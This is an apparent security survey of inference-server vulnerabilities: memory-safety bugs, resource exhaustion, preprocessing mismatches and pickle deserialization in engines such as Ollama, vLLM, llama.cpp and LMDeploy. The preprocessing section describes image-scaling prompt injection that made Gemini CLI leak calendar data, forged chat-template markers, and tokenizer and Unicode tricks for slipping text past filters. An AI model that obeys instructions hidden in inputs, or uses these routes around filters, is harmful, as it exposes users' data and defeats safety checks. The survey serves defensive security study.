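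Suppose the header declares a tensor of a million values, at two bytes each, but the file contains only a thousand. Ollama would read the tensor's 2,000 bytes and then continue into neighbouring memory, up to 2 million bytes in all. It would convert everything it read into weights and save them in the new model, so the model's file would contain traces of data the server had recently held in memory.

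According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the discoverers' advisory, the leaked data could include users' prompts, operators' instructions to models, API keys and source code that people had submitted for review. An attacker could then use Ollama's feature for publishing models to send the file containing this data to a server elsewhere. If the Ollama server had no proxy in front of it, the attacker needed no password for any of this. An anonymous caller could supply a model file through an ordinary request, so attackers who send requests and attackers who supply model files are not always separate groups.

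Ollama's developers wrote this code in Go, which normally checks every array access and stops the program if one is out of bounds. But Go's "unsafe" package lets programmers bypass these checks, and The Hacker News traces the flaw to its use in the conversion code. A safer language reduces such faults only where programmers keep its protections, and they are most tempted to bypass them in code that has to process billions of numbers quickly.

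The fix compares the declared number of values with the actual buffer size before the conversion starts. Ollama released it in version 0.17.1 on February 25, 2026, but the vulnerability was not publicly disclosed until May 5 (NewMaxx, 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*). Ollama did not present the release as a security update, so the release notes gave operators no reason to hurry (@IT, 2026, *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か*). Cyera asked MITRE for a CVE number but got no answer for months, and another authorized organisation, Echo, eventually assigned one. For about ten weeks, a fix was available, but automatic scanners had no CVE record for identifying the servers that still needed it.

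### Checks that skip the empty case

A program may contain the right check but fail to run it. llama.cpp's optional RPC server lets several machines share the work of running one model. A client connects to the server, places tensors in its memory and requests computations on them. The server must check that each tensor lies inside a buffer it has reserved.

In CVE-2026-137567, the server skipped this check if the destination of a copy was a tensor with no elements. An empty tensor occupies no memory, so the programmer may have thought the check unnecessary. But the server still carried out the copy, and the client could choose a destination outside the buffer. According to the official description, reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), clients can also ask the server for the addresses of its buffers. Address randomization therefore offers little protection. An attacker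 could crash the server or execute code on it.

The llama.cpp RPC server is a niche feature. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the flaw doesn't affect someone who runs llama.cpp on one machine and has never started the RPC server. The server has no authentication, and its maintainers describe it as "fragile and insecure" and warn against using it on an open network. Builds b11450 to b12657 are vulnerable. The fix, b12658, came out on November 24, 2026, two days before the disclosure, and Faisal found no reports of attacks by late November.

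The same component has failed in similar ways before:

- In 2024, it used a memory address supplied by the client without checking it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024). Build b3561 fixed this.
- In 2026, it skipped all its bounds checks if a field that identified the tensor's buffer was zero. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* reports that an attacker could read and write any of the process's memory. Build b8492 fixed this.

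A zero caused two of the problems, and an empty array caused numpy's endless loop. Programmers often treat zero as meaning "nothing here" and write a shortcut for it, but a client can send a zero as easily as any other number. The deeper problem is probably that the protocol has clients refer to tensors by raw memory addresses. If clients used numbered labels and the server looked up the addresses, a missing check could do less harm.

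### Exhausting a server with one request

Some requests stop a server without any out-of-bounds access. The declared sizes are accurate and the buffers are big enough, but the program allocates so much memory that the operating system kills it.

Compression lets a sender use a lot of a server's memory with a small file. A picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes up 7.5 gigabytes once decoded, at three bytes per pixel, but if it is all one colour, the file may be smaller than ten megabytes. The image library's pixel limit normally protects vLLM from such files.

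In CVE-2026-116177, vLLM's own code undid this protection. vLLM prepares images with separate code for each family of models, and the code for the Nemotron-VL family changed the image library's pixel limit when it started up. That limit is a single setting shared by the whole process. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that a caller without a key could then exhaust the server's memory with a suitable image. The mistake was in a different file from the function that checks an image's size, so a programmer who read only that function would not have found it.

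The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x and has a CVSS score of 7.5. Ferris argues that the score understates the harm because GPU servers are expensive, slow to restart and often busy with jobs that cannot resume where they stopped, factors that CVSS does not measure.

Other vLLM flaws involve limits that don't prevent excessive memory use. The speech transcription service accepts files of up to 25 megabytes, but that limit applies to the compressed file. Corgea's reprint of another maintainers' advisory describes a permitted file containing about 8.7 hours of very low-quality audio. Decoding it produces 5.7 gigabytes of data, 232 times the size of the upload, and joining the pieces into a second copy raises peak memory use to about 14.9 gigabytes. vLLM also had a 30-second limit on clip length, but applied it only after decoding the entire file.

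vLLM versions 0.22.0 and 0.23.0 read the whole upload into memory before checking whether it exceeded the file size limit, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55646*. Version 0.24.0 fixed this.

vLLM normally takes 32 frames from each video clip. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026), the code did not apply this limit to video submitted as a list of separate pictures, so one request could contain thousands of frames. Version 0.19.0 added the check.

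Plain text can have the same effect. One of vLLM's interfaces accepts a list of prompts in a single request, and the list had no maximum length until version 0.26.0, according to NixOS's security tracker. vLLM created a separate job for each prompt, so one customer with a valid key could use up the engine's memory and its slots for new requests. A limit on requests per minute would not have prevented this, because a single request was enough.

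vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* is newer than the repairs for all these flaws, but other engines have had similar ones. In llama.cpp, according to Faisal, a caller could hang the web server and exhaust its memory through its handling of grammars, the rules that force a model's answer into a particular format. Build b12604 fixed that. OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0 contains an unbounded resource allocation vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in LMDeploy, another engine for language models. A component that directs traffic between its servers let callers without a key exhaust its memory. The record, published on November 26, 2026, lists every version from 0.9.0 through 0.18.0 as affected.

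A single-pixel image could also stop a vLLM server, according to OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026). An image reaches the model as an array with three dimensions (height, width and colour channels), and different programs put them in different orders. When the height and width were both one pixel, vLLM could mistake one dimension for another. The resulting arrays had incompatible shapes, and the error stopped the whole server when it should have rejected only that request.

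### When can a caller reach a fault in low-level code?

Most machine-learning programmers write Python, but frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch do the underlying computation in thousands of *kernels*. These are routines in C++ or similar languages that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tensors. Many kernels crash if they receive strange enough inputs, but it is less obvious which of these crashes matter to someone running an inference service.

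*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that finds kernel crashes that Python code can cause. The tool fuzzes each kernel directly, which means running it on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. It generates tensors of the type each kernel expects, but with unusual values or shapes, such as enormous numbers, many dimensions or a dimension of size zero. When a kernel crashes, the tool looks up which Python function leads to it and writes a short Python program that passes the same input through that function. If that program also crashes, ordinary Python code can trigger the fault.

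Testing the whole program through its inputs is less effective for this purpose. Many fuzzers favour inputs that make the program run new parts of its code. Xiao and colleagues found that this strategy gives little guidance with a trained classifier, because almost every image passes through the same layers in the same order.

Of 1,159 kernels tested in versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch from before the rise of specialized language-model engines, 184 crashed. The tool reproduced 135 of these crashes (73%) from Python. Most of the other 49 were in kernels that Python code could not call directly. In PyTorch, 31 had no corresponding Python function, and in TensorFlow, 8 were either not exposed to Python or no longer used there. Four more crashes did not occur in the released version of TensorFlow. The remaining six needed inputs too complicated for the tool to construct, which does not show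 whether an attacker could trigger them.

Many of the 135 crashes would have been of little use for anything but stopping a program.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The program detected a problem and stopped itself | 56 |
| Arithmetic error, such as division by zero | 20 |
| Use of a null pointer (one that points to nothing) | 28 |
| Other invalid reads and writes, which an attacker might control | 27 |
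| Invalid memory access on a GPU, which the researchers could not analyse further | 4 |

Only 27 of the 135 crashes (20%) looked like a possible route to reading or changing memory at will, and Christou and colleagues did not try to build complete attacks with them. Inputs with unusual dimensions, including zero, caused 46 crashes, more than any other kind of input. As a result of the work, the frameworks' developers fixed 61 vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVE numbers. Of the 39, 22 were for cases in which TensorFlow detected a problem and deliberately shut down. Shutting down is reasonable in a researcher's experiment, but it is a vulnerability in a shared service, where one caller's bad input should produce an error message for that caller alone.

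A crash that can be triggered from Python can't always be triggered over the network. An attacker can trigger one of these crashes in a running service only if the model uses the faulty kernel and the attacker controls the value that makes it fail. A service that resizes every photograph to fixed dimensions, for example, gives callers no control over the tensor's shape. Most of the 135 crashes therefore probably posed no danger to a typical image classifier, but could have threatened a service that let customers submit their own tensors or models. Closed systems are also at some risk. Xiao and colleagues point out that if a camera sends its pictures to a model in the cloud, someone could learn the camera's protocol and send malformed data straight to the server.

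vLLM provides a case in which the whole path existed. Normally a caller sends text, and the engine turns it into *embeddings*, the vectors of numbers that the model works with. An optional feature lets callers send embeddings directly, and these can take the form of a *sparse tensor*, which saves space by listing only the values that are not zero, together with their positions. A position may be negative or lie beyond the end of the tensor. PyTorch can check for this, but doesn't do so by default.

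Skipping the check by default is tolerable if the program itself produced the tensor, but it became a vulnerability once vLLM accepted sparse tensors from callers. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* lists crashes and exhausted resources as the likely results and memory corruption as a possible one. The developers had responded to an earlier report, CVE-2025-62164, by turning the feature off by default. Operators who needed it turned it back on and remained vulnerable until version 0.13.0.

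## How can the model receive something other than what was sent or checked?

In a *preprocessing mismatch*, a service handles a request without crashing or corrupting memory but gives the model something different from what a person or a filter examined. This usually happens because two programs interpret the same bytes differently, although each does its own job correctly. Xiao and colleagues noticed an early case in 2017, when they found that machine-learning frameworks and desktop image viewers did not always parse an image file the same way. An attacker could use the difference to slip bad examples into a training set without its managers noticing.

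Such a mismatch is a software fault, because replacing the model's weights would not fix it. If a resizer turns a picture of a sheep into a picture of a wolf, even a perfect model will answer "wolf".

### How shrinking a picture can change it

Suppose a service shrinks a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each ten-by-ten block and ignores the rest, so the model receives only 1% of the original pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels the resizer copies can change them to hide a wolf in a picture of a sheep. The model then receives a picture of a wolf, although a person looking at the full picture mostly sees a sheep.

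Two years after the 2017 study, two of its authors and three other researchers automated this attack. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, treated it as an optimization problem. Given a large picture *S* (the sheep) and a small one *T* (the wolf), a program looks for the smallest change Δ such that

|scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*| ≤ ε

at every pixel, where ε is a small tolerance. The attack worked on the default resizing methods in all three frameworks they tested (Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch).

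They also attacked image-recognition services run by Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which did not disclose how they resized pictures. The likely possibilities were few enough that 150 test images covered every combination of 100 sizes, two software libraries and three methods. They then collected 935 pictures in 17 categories, none of them sheep or anything similar, and hid a sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for all 935. Microsoft's service, which returned several kinds of description, tagged more than 60% of the pictures as sheep with over 0.9 confidence. When the paper came out, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent had confirmed the problem and were working on fixes, while Microsoft had acknowledged it and was discussing solutions with the researchers.

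The attack works only if the picture is much larger than the model's input, and dark specks are hard to hide on a white background. Cropping or blurring before the resize can also spoil it, unless the attacker knows exactly what the service does.

### Why some resizers resist

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained which resizers are vulnerable. Most methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of the original pixels inside a small window. If the window is σ pixels wide and high, and the resizer shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of β, the share of original pixels that it uses is at most

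σ<sup>2</sup> / β<sup>2</sup>

up to a maximum of 100%. The researchers read the source code of three common libraries to find the size of the window. For a tenfold reduction, their findings give these figures:

| Method and library | Window width in pixels | Share of original pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (OpenCV, TensorFlow, Pillow) | 1 | 1% |
| Bilinear (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 2 | at most 4% |
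| Bicubic (OpenCV, TensorFlow) | 4 | at most 16% |
| Area (OpenCV, TensorFlow, Pillow) | 10 | 100% |
| Bilinear (Pillow) | 20 | 100%, with overlapping windows |
| Bicubic (Pillow) | 40 | 100%, with overlapping windows |

The safer resizers widen the window as the reduction gets larger, so they never skip a pixel. An operator can't tell from the method's name whether a resizer does this. A filter that uses Pillow and an engine that uses OpenCV would produce different pictures from the same file even if both were set to "bilinear".

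Using every pixel when shrinking an image makes the attack harder to hide, but it doesn't always stop the hidden picture from reaching the model. Even with Pillow's bilinear method, the classifier recognized the hidden picture 87% of the time, though the attack had to change so many pixels that the picture became visible. In a test, 36 people always spotted it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed most of the hidden pictures once the images were shrunk more than fivefold.

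Area scaling gives every pixel in a block equal weight, and the standard attack did not work against it. Area scaling is slower than methods that skip pixels, and the averaging can blur details that a model needs.

Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter for services that keep another resizing method. The filter runs before the resizer and replaces each pixel the resizer will use with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours the resizer will also use. An attacker would have to change about half the pixels in each neighbourhood to control the result, which is hard to hide. The work grows with the square of the reduction factor, so the filter is slowest on very large pictures.

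The paper's claim that this defence prevents every variant of the attack applies only to attacks that use scaling alone. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) combines scaling with the slight alterations that make a model misread a picture, and presents techniques to get around the defences.

### Hidden instructions in uploaded pictures

Early image classifiers needed pictures of a fixed size. Newer models are often more flexible, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) used this shrinking to deliver a *prompt injection*, an instruction placed in material a model reads, which the model follows as if its user had given it.

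The main demonstration connected Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, to Zapier, a service that lets the assistant act in other applications. The default configuration approved every action without asking the user. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. Shrinking the picture made its hidden instructions legible, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

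The researchers made similar attacks work on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product. They first had to identify each system's resizer by sending test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles. Vertex AI Studio made the deception easier by displaying the full-size picture while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and reports no reply or fix from Google or Genspark.

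The preprocessing mismatch was only one cause of the calendar theft. The model also followed instructions in an image, and the assistant acted on them without the user's confirmation. If Google had only replaced the resizer, an attacker could still have tried putting visible instructions in an image and hoping the user didn't look closely.

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tested such attacks against one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack that adapted its images succeeded 84.5% of the time across a range of reduction factors, while fixed attacks averaged 32.1%.

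General-purpose defences may do little against newer versions of the attack. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) reports a test on 100 generated images combining ten hidden messages with ten background descriptions. The attack succeeded on 68% with no defence and on 67% to 69% with generic preprocessing defences. A dedicated detector called ScaleGuard did better. It was tested on 40 new attack images, with the attacker given access to the detector and the attack adapted to it. Eleven of the attacks succeeded without ScaleGuard but failed with it, and none did the reverse.

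The same problem can occur with audio, as it did when vLLM combined audio channels differently from ordinary players. A talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, summarized in Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the Trail of Bits work to audio conversion and other preprocessing steps.

### Details that disappear

Conversely, a person can see a detail that leaves no trace in what the model receives. Any reduction in size makes this possible, because there are far more large pictures than small ones. With 256 shades of grey, there are 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible pictures of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels but only 256<sup>10,000</sup> of 100 by 100, so an average of 256<sup>990,000</sup> large pictures shrink to each small one.

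Nearly all of those are meaningless noise. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs that differ in a way that matters to a person. The simplest example uses area scaling, which can halve a picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels. Making one pixel 20 levels brighter and the neighbour it is averaged with 20 levels darker leaves the average unchanged. Repeating this down two columns draws a visible line that vanishes when the service resizes the picture. For bicubic scaling to half size, changes in the proportions 1, −3, 3, −1 across four neighbouring columns also cancel out.

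The researchers used such patterns to add marks to pictures. In one pair, the first picture had three marks and the second had two, so a question about the number of marks had a different correct answer for each. After resizing, the two pictures were identical in every bit, so further reasoning could not help a model tell them apart. They made 45 pairs for three vision models, and all 45 matched exactly after processing, while none of the 147 control attempts did.

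The researchers could tell whether the method would work from the resize settings alone, without access to the model. Of the 20 configurations they examined, it worked for the 17 that shrank pictures by a whole-number factor. They ruled it out for the other three.

Area scaling resists the sheep-and-wolf attack but not this one, because averaging makes the changes cancel. The practical danger is probably smaller, though. Ordinary photographs rarely have a suitable size, and only 8 of 200 benchmark images ended up with clearly legible marks, even after the researchers resized them to suit the method. Some services also pass pictures to the model at their original size, which rules the method out. But an attacker can choose the size of an upload, and a service that relies on a model to find small marks on documents could miss one that a person would see.

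### The same problem in text

A chat template marks who wrote each part of a conversation with reserved tokens, each of which has its own number in the model's vocabulary. A customer can type the characters that spell the marker for the start of the operator's instructions. A tokenizer that treats those characters as ordinary text will split them into several tokens with no special meaning. But some software joins the whole conversation into one string and then tokenizes it with marker recognition turned on. The customer's characters then become the same reserved token as the operator's marker, and the text after them is formatted as an instruction from the operator.

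The model can't tell from a marker's reserved number who wrote the marker. A forged marker therefore differs from a plain-text request to "ignore your instructions", which a better-trained model could refuse. To prevent forged markers, the service can tokenize the customer's text separately, with marker recognition off, and let only the template add reserved numbers.

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's writing systems, causes another kind of mismatch because it often has several ways to write what looks like the same text. The letter é can be one character or an e followed by an accent, and Latin letters also come in a second set as wide as Chinese characters. Many programs *normalize* text, meaning they convert such variants to a standard form. If a filter searches for a forbidden word before normalization, it will miss the word written in wide letters,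 and a later component may then convert those letters into the forbidden word. A program that removes reserved markers before normalizing can fail in the same way, because normalization may create a new marker.

Normalizing first fixes these cases, but it does not merge all lookalike characters. For example, the Latin *a* and the Cyrillic *а* remain different. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that strings that look identical can produce different tokens.

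Even if a filter and a model receive the same string, they may split it into different tokens. Many filters are small language models with their own tokenizers. A misspelt word might break into fragments that are rare in the filter's training data, while a larger model with another tokenizer identifies the word from context. Filters can also have shorter length limits. If a filter reads only the first 512 tokens of a request and the model reads 100,000, the customer can put the forbidden part after the first 512.

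A model can also receive text that the person using it cannot see. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes emails containing invisible characters that Gemini reads when it summarizes the message. Google called this social engineering, meaning a trick played on the user, and declined to fix it. That seems a poor description, since the user cannot see the text. White text on a white background works similarly. According to *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026), website owners used it to fool search engines 25 years ago, and it has now appeared in a US court filing.

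### Who should fix a mismatch?

In most cases the fault is that nothing ensures the filter checks the same picture the model receives, and whoever connected the filter to the resizer is best placed to notice. A vulnerable resizer does no harm of this kind if nobody makes a decision based on the full-size picture, and a filter is reliable if the model receives the same input. The resizing library's maintainers can reasonably say that nearest-neighbour scaling has always skipped pixels and that some users need the speed. The filter's supplier can reasonably say that it gave the right verdict on the picture it received. Two programs can also parse the same web address differently, so that one approves it and the other connects somewhere else.

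The fault lies more with the converter when it is an unsafe default. A resizer that ignores 96% of a picture works badly even without an attacker, and many developers who use a framework never choose a resizing method.

Sometimes the checker cannot read text that the model can. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the security company DeepKeep skewed the text in an image so that scanners could not extract it but the models could still read it. Image conversion did not cause this failure, so a better resizer would not have prevented it.

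Whether anyone fixes a mismatch may depend on who owns the parts. The four companies in the 2019 tests ran their own resizers and models, and all acknowledged the problem. vLLM's maintainers could correct their audio code by themselves. But when an operator combines a filter from one supplier, an engine from another and a chat template from a third, no single supplier is clearly responsible. Such a mismatch is also less likely to get a public record, because the CVE Program does not normally treat bypassing a detection filter as a vulnerability.

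### Comparing the repairs

One fix is to run the filter after the conversion, on the picture or text that the model will receive. This works against the sheep-and-wolf attack whatever resizer the service uses. Filtering is harder when the service makes several pictures from one. For one of the models that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested, the software cuts an image into nine tiles and adds a thumbnail, so a filter would have to scan ten pictures and might miss text that runs across two tiles. If the filter shrinks the pictures again to fit its own model, it will again check something different from what the main model receives. With text, the service can turn the final tokens back into characters and scan those, although reserved markers need separate handling.

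A program can also compare the picture before and after resizing. Xiao and colleagues compared the colours, using a scale where 1 means the same distribution of shades. An ordinary picture and its reduced version scored 0.96, while an attack image and its reduced version scored 0.50. An attacker could probably narrow that gap by choosing two pictures with similar colours. Zeeshan and Satti recommend checking that a picture keeps the same content at several sizes.

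Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of the converted input, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. A preview would have given the Gemini CLI user a chance to notice the hidden instructions. It is little use to a company that processes receipts in bulk overnight with nobody watching. It also doesn't help if the uploader is the attacker, such as someone trying to get a banned image past a content filter.

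The most thorough fix is to convert each input once, when it arrives, and give the result to every later component. This also covers pictures sent as web addresses. If the filter and the engine each download the picture, the website can send them different ones, even if both use the same decoder and resizer. Converting once is fairly easy for text, because normalization takes little compute and a filter can read the same string as the model. It is harder for pictures, because the filter and the model often need different sizes.

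A service can avoid shrinking pictures by refusing uploads that are too large, which Trail of Bits prefers to any choice of resizer. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues considered a stricter rule, accepting only pictures of the model's input size, and judged it unworkable for many internet services because users' pictures vary so much in size. A maximum size is more practical now that many models accept a range of dimensions. A limit still doesn't protect the service from text that the model can read but a scanner can't. Trail of Bits considers broader defences against prompt injection stronger than any change to the resizing, and recommends that an assistant get the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action.

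## Why do inference servers run code hidden in data?

Some data formats can contain instructions that a program carries out as it reads the data. An attacker who sends a server data in such a format may be able to run code before any model receives an input, whereas instructions hidden in a picture do harm only if a model reads and follows them.

The format behind most of these cases is pickle, which comes with Python, the language of most machine-learning software.

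### How pickle rebuilds an object

A Python program keeps its data in objects. The object for a customer's request might hold the prompt, a time limit and some images. To send an object to another process or save it to disk, the program first turns it into a sequence of bytes. The program that reads those bytes then *deserializes* them, or turns them back into an object.

Pickle stores an object as a list of steps for rebuilding it. Some steps only produce values, such as a number or a list. Others call a function, because many objects need setup that plain values can't describe. For these steps, the data names a Python function and its arguments, and the program loading the data calls that function. Normally the function just puts the object back together. But whoever wrote the data chose the function, and the program will call it even if it deletes files or starts other programs.

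Pickle's designers intended unpickling to run functions that a message names, so this behavior won't be patched. A program therefore has to check a message before unpickling it. If it checks the object's type only afterward, any function that the message named has already run.

Other formats hold only values and have no instruction for calling a function. JSON can represent text, numbers, true and false, an empty value, lists and named fields. MessagePack, or msgpack, stores much the same values in fewer bytes. Safetensors, a format for model weights, has a header with each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The receiving program has to build its own objects from these values, which takes more code than unpickling them in one line. Data in a values-only format can still include a false size, as in Ollama's GGUF flaw, or a value that the program later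 uses unsafely.

### Messages between a server's own processes

Many engines use the ZeroMQ library to pass messages between their processes. PyZMQ, which makes ZeroMQ available in Python, has a function, *recv_pyobj*, that receives a message and unpickles it. The PyZMQ documentation warns that calling it means "explicitly trusting incoming messages with full arbitrary code execution". It describes such functions as conveniences for learning and demonstration.

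In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for its Llama language models, accepted ZeroMQ messages over the network without authentication and unpickled whatever arrived (Lumelsky, 2025, *ShadowMQ*), so anyone who could reach the port could run code on the server. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, but the researchers later found nearly identical code in five other projects.

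| Software | CVE | What its developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with a JSON-based format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the flaw in the old engine, but made an unaffected engine the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Kept pickle, but added a check on each message's origin |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
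| SGLang | None when Lumelsky wrote | Made incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None when Lumelsky wrote | Had not fixed it by November 2025 |

NVIDIA's fix uses an *HMAC*, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver, which has the same key, recomputes the code before unpickling the message and discards the message if the codes differ. This blocks messages from senders without the key. But a process that has the key can still run code on the others, so the fix is weaker than Meta's or Modular's. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) lists TensorRT-LLM 0.18.2 as the fixed version.

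vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix its flaw, according to their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025). Lumelsky nevertheless counts it as fixed. The old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and the maintainers considered the repair "fairly invasive". An operator who had turned the old engine back on and ran one model across several machines was therefore still vulnerable.

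SGLang's trouble continued in 2026, when Orca Security reported more unsafe deserialization in it, with three new CVE numbers.

### Did the flaw spread by copying?

The best evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Lumelsky also traces the code in Modular's Max Server to both vLLM and SGLang. The developers who adapted this code kept its unsafe unpickling.

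The evidence of copying is weaker for the other projects. TensorRT-LLM had nearly the same pattern, but Lumelsky names no file that NVIDIA's programmers took from elsewhere. The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause of them all, but Lumelsky gives no example of code that came from Llama Stack. Meta's flaw may simply be the first one the researchers found.

Programmers could also have made this mistake independently. *recv_pyobj* is the quickest way to receive a Python object through ZeroMQ, and Lumelsky points out that code-writing tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. According to Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), LightLLM, another engine, unpickled messages from unauthenticated callers in versions up to 1.1.0. It received them over WebSocket rather than ZeroMQ, so its programmers can't have introduced the flaw by copying a *recv_pyobj*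 call.

Both things probably happened. Either way, fixing one project doesn't fix the others, and SGLang's users won't learn from a CVE for vLLM that they should check their own servers. Searching for every place that unpickles network data would be a better way to find more cases than searching for copied files.

### The same mistake in 2026

New cases kept appearing after Lumelsky's article. CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (April 2026) described one in KTransformers, which speeds up language models.

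In CVE-2026-76850, a vulnerability in LMDeploy, a check came too late. LMDeploy can run the prefill phase on some machines and the decoding phase on others, which is called *disaggregated serving*. The machines send one another short messages about which parts of the KV cache they can free. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, LMDeploy checked that each message was of the right type only after deserializing it.

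An attacker didn't need to reach the port that carried these messages. *CVE-2026-76850*, a write-up for operators, explains that the engine connected to whatever address an ordinary web request gave it. The server required no API key for that request unless the operator had set one. An outsider could therefore make the engine connect to the outsider's own machine and unpickle the data that machine sent.

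A firewall that blocked incoming connections to the messaging port would not have helped, because the engine opened the connection itself. Encrypting the messages and checking keys would not have been enough either, since the engine would have set up its secure connection with whichever machine the request named. LMDeploy's developers switched to JSON in version 0.16.0, which came out on August 19, 2026, three weeks after the first public report. The program now checks the contents of each message before using it, and logs and skips any that don't fit. Versions from 0.9.2 up to 0.16.0 are vulnerable, but only with disaggregated serving turned on. (Version 0.16.0 still has LMDeploy's separate memory-exhaustion flaw.)

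LMCache, which stores KV caches and shares them among engines such as vLLM, had a similar flaw. In its multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server that worker processes contact through ZeroMQ. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the server required no login and unpickled part of a message while reading its arguments, before checking the message's type. Most of the message was in MessagePack, a safe format that allows custom types, but LMCache's programmers had added a type that contained pickled data.

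The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on October 7, 2026, before a fixed version existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published on October 16, lists the flaw as present from version 0.3.9 and fixed in 0.5.6. The new version no longer uses pickle in these messages and accepts only a fixed list of types.

Version 0.3.9 came out in October 2025, a year after Meta fixed Llama Stack. By then the danger was well known, at least to people who followed security news. A programmer who called pickle directly could not have learned of it from PyZMQ's documentation.

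### Do these ports belong on a private network?

The usual justification for such code is that strangers should never be able to reach it. For example, vLLM's security guide requires operators to place machines that share a model on an isolated network.

There are fair reasons not to check every message on an internal network. Checking takes time, and an intruder on the network can usually find other things to attack. vLLM's maintainers also believed that few people ran the old engine across several machines, so it was reasonable not to rebuild a component that most users had stopped using.

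But operators can follow the advice only if the software allows it. vLLM can use Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between machines. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* explains that this feature unpickled messages received on ports that listened on all of a machine's network connections, and that no setting could restrict the ports to a private connection. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0. vLLM 0.8.0 fixed it.

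In another case, the setting existed but didn't work as operators would expect. vLLM used PyTorch's TCPStore, which helps processes on different machines coordinate. An operator could give TCPStore a private address, but according to OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv*, it used that address only for outgoing connections and still listened on every network the machine belonged to. PyTorch's developers considered this intentional. vLLM's developers added a workaround in version 0.8.5.

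The examples that come with software can also undo a safe default. By default, LMCache's server accepted connections only from its own machine, but the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, made the server listen on every network interface. An operator who copied this official example might reasonably have believed it was the recommended setup. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, the account with full control of the system inside the container. Version 0.5.6 corrects both the example and the images.

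A private network offers little protection once an attacker controls one machine on it. In the old vLLM engine, secondary machines connected to a primary one and unpickled the data it sent. Debian's *CVE-2025-30165* notes that an attacker who took over the primary machine could use this to take over the rest. Some operators don't isolate the ports at all, and Lumelsky's team found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet.

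Network isolation is useful, but it is a poor substitute for removing pickle. Modular and LMDeploy both made that change quickly. vLLM's maintainers may well have had a harder job, but the argument for leaving old code alone doesn't justify using pickle in new code.

### Model files that contain code

An engine can also run hidden code when it loads a model, in which case the attacker is the supplier of the model's files.

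Early neural networks used standard layers, and a short configuration file could describe how they fitted together. But inventors of newer designs often need to distribute Python code that specifies how to use the weights. Python's pickle format makes it easy to save the whole model as one object, so for years many people shared models that way.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats of five widely used frameworks. These are some of the main options:

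| Format or setting | What the file contains | Risk from an untrusted file |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, *weights_only* off | A pickled model | It can run any code |
| PyTorch, *weights_only* on | Pickled weights, which a restricted reader accepts only as tensors and simple values | Much lower, but the user must get the model's code separately |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | It can run code, and TensorFlow's developers warn against loading untrusted files |
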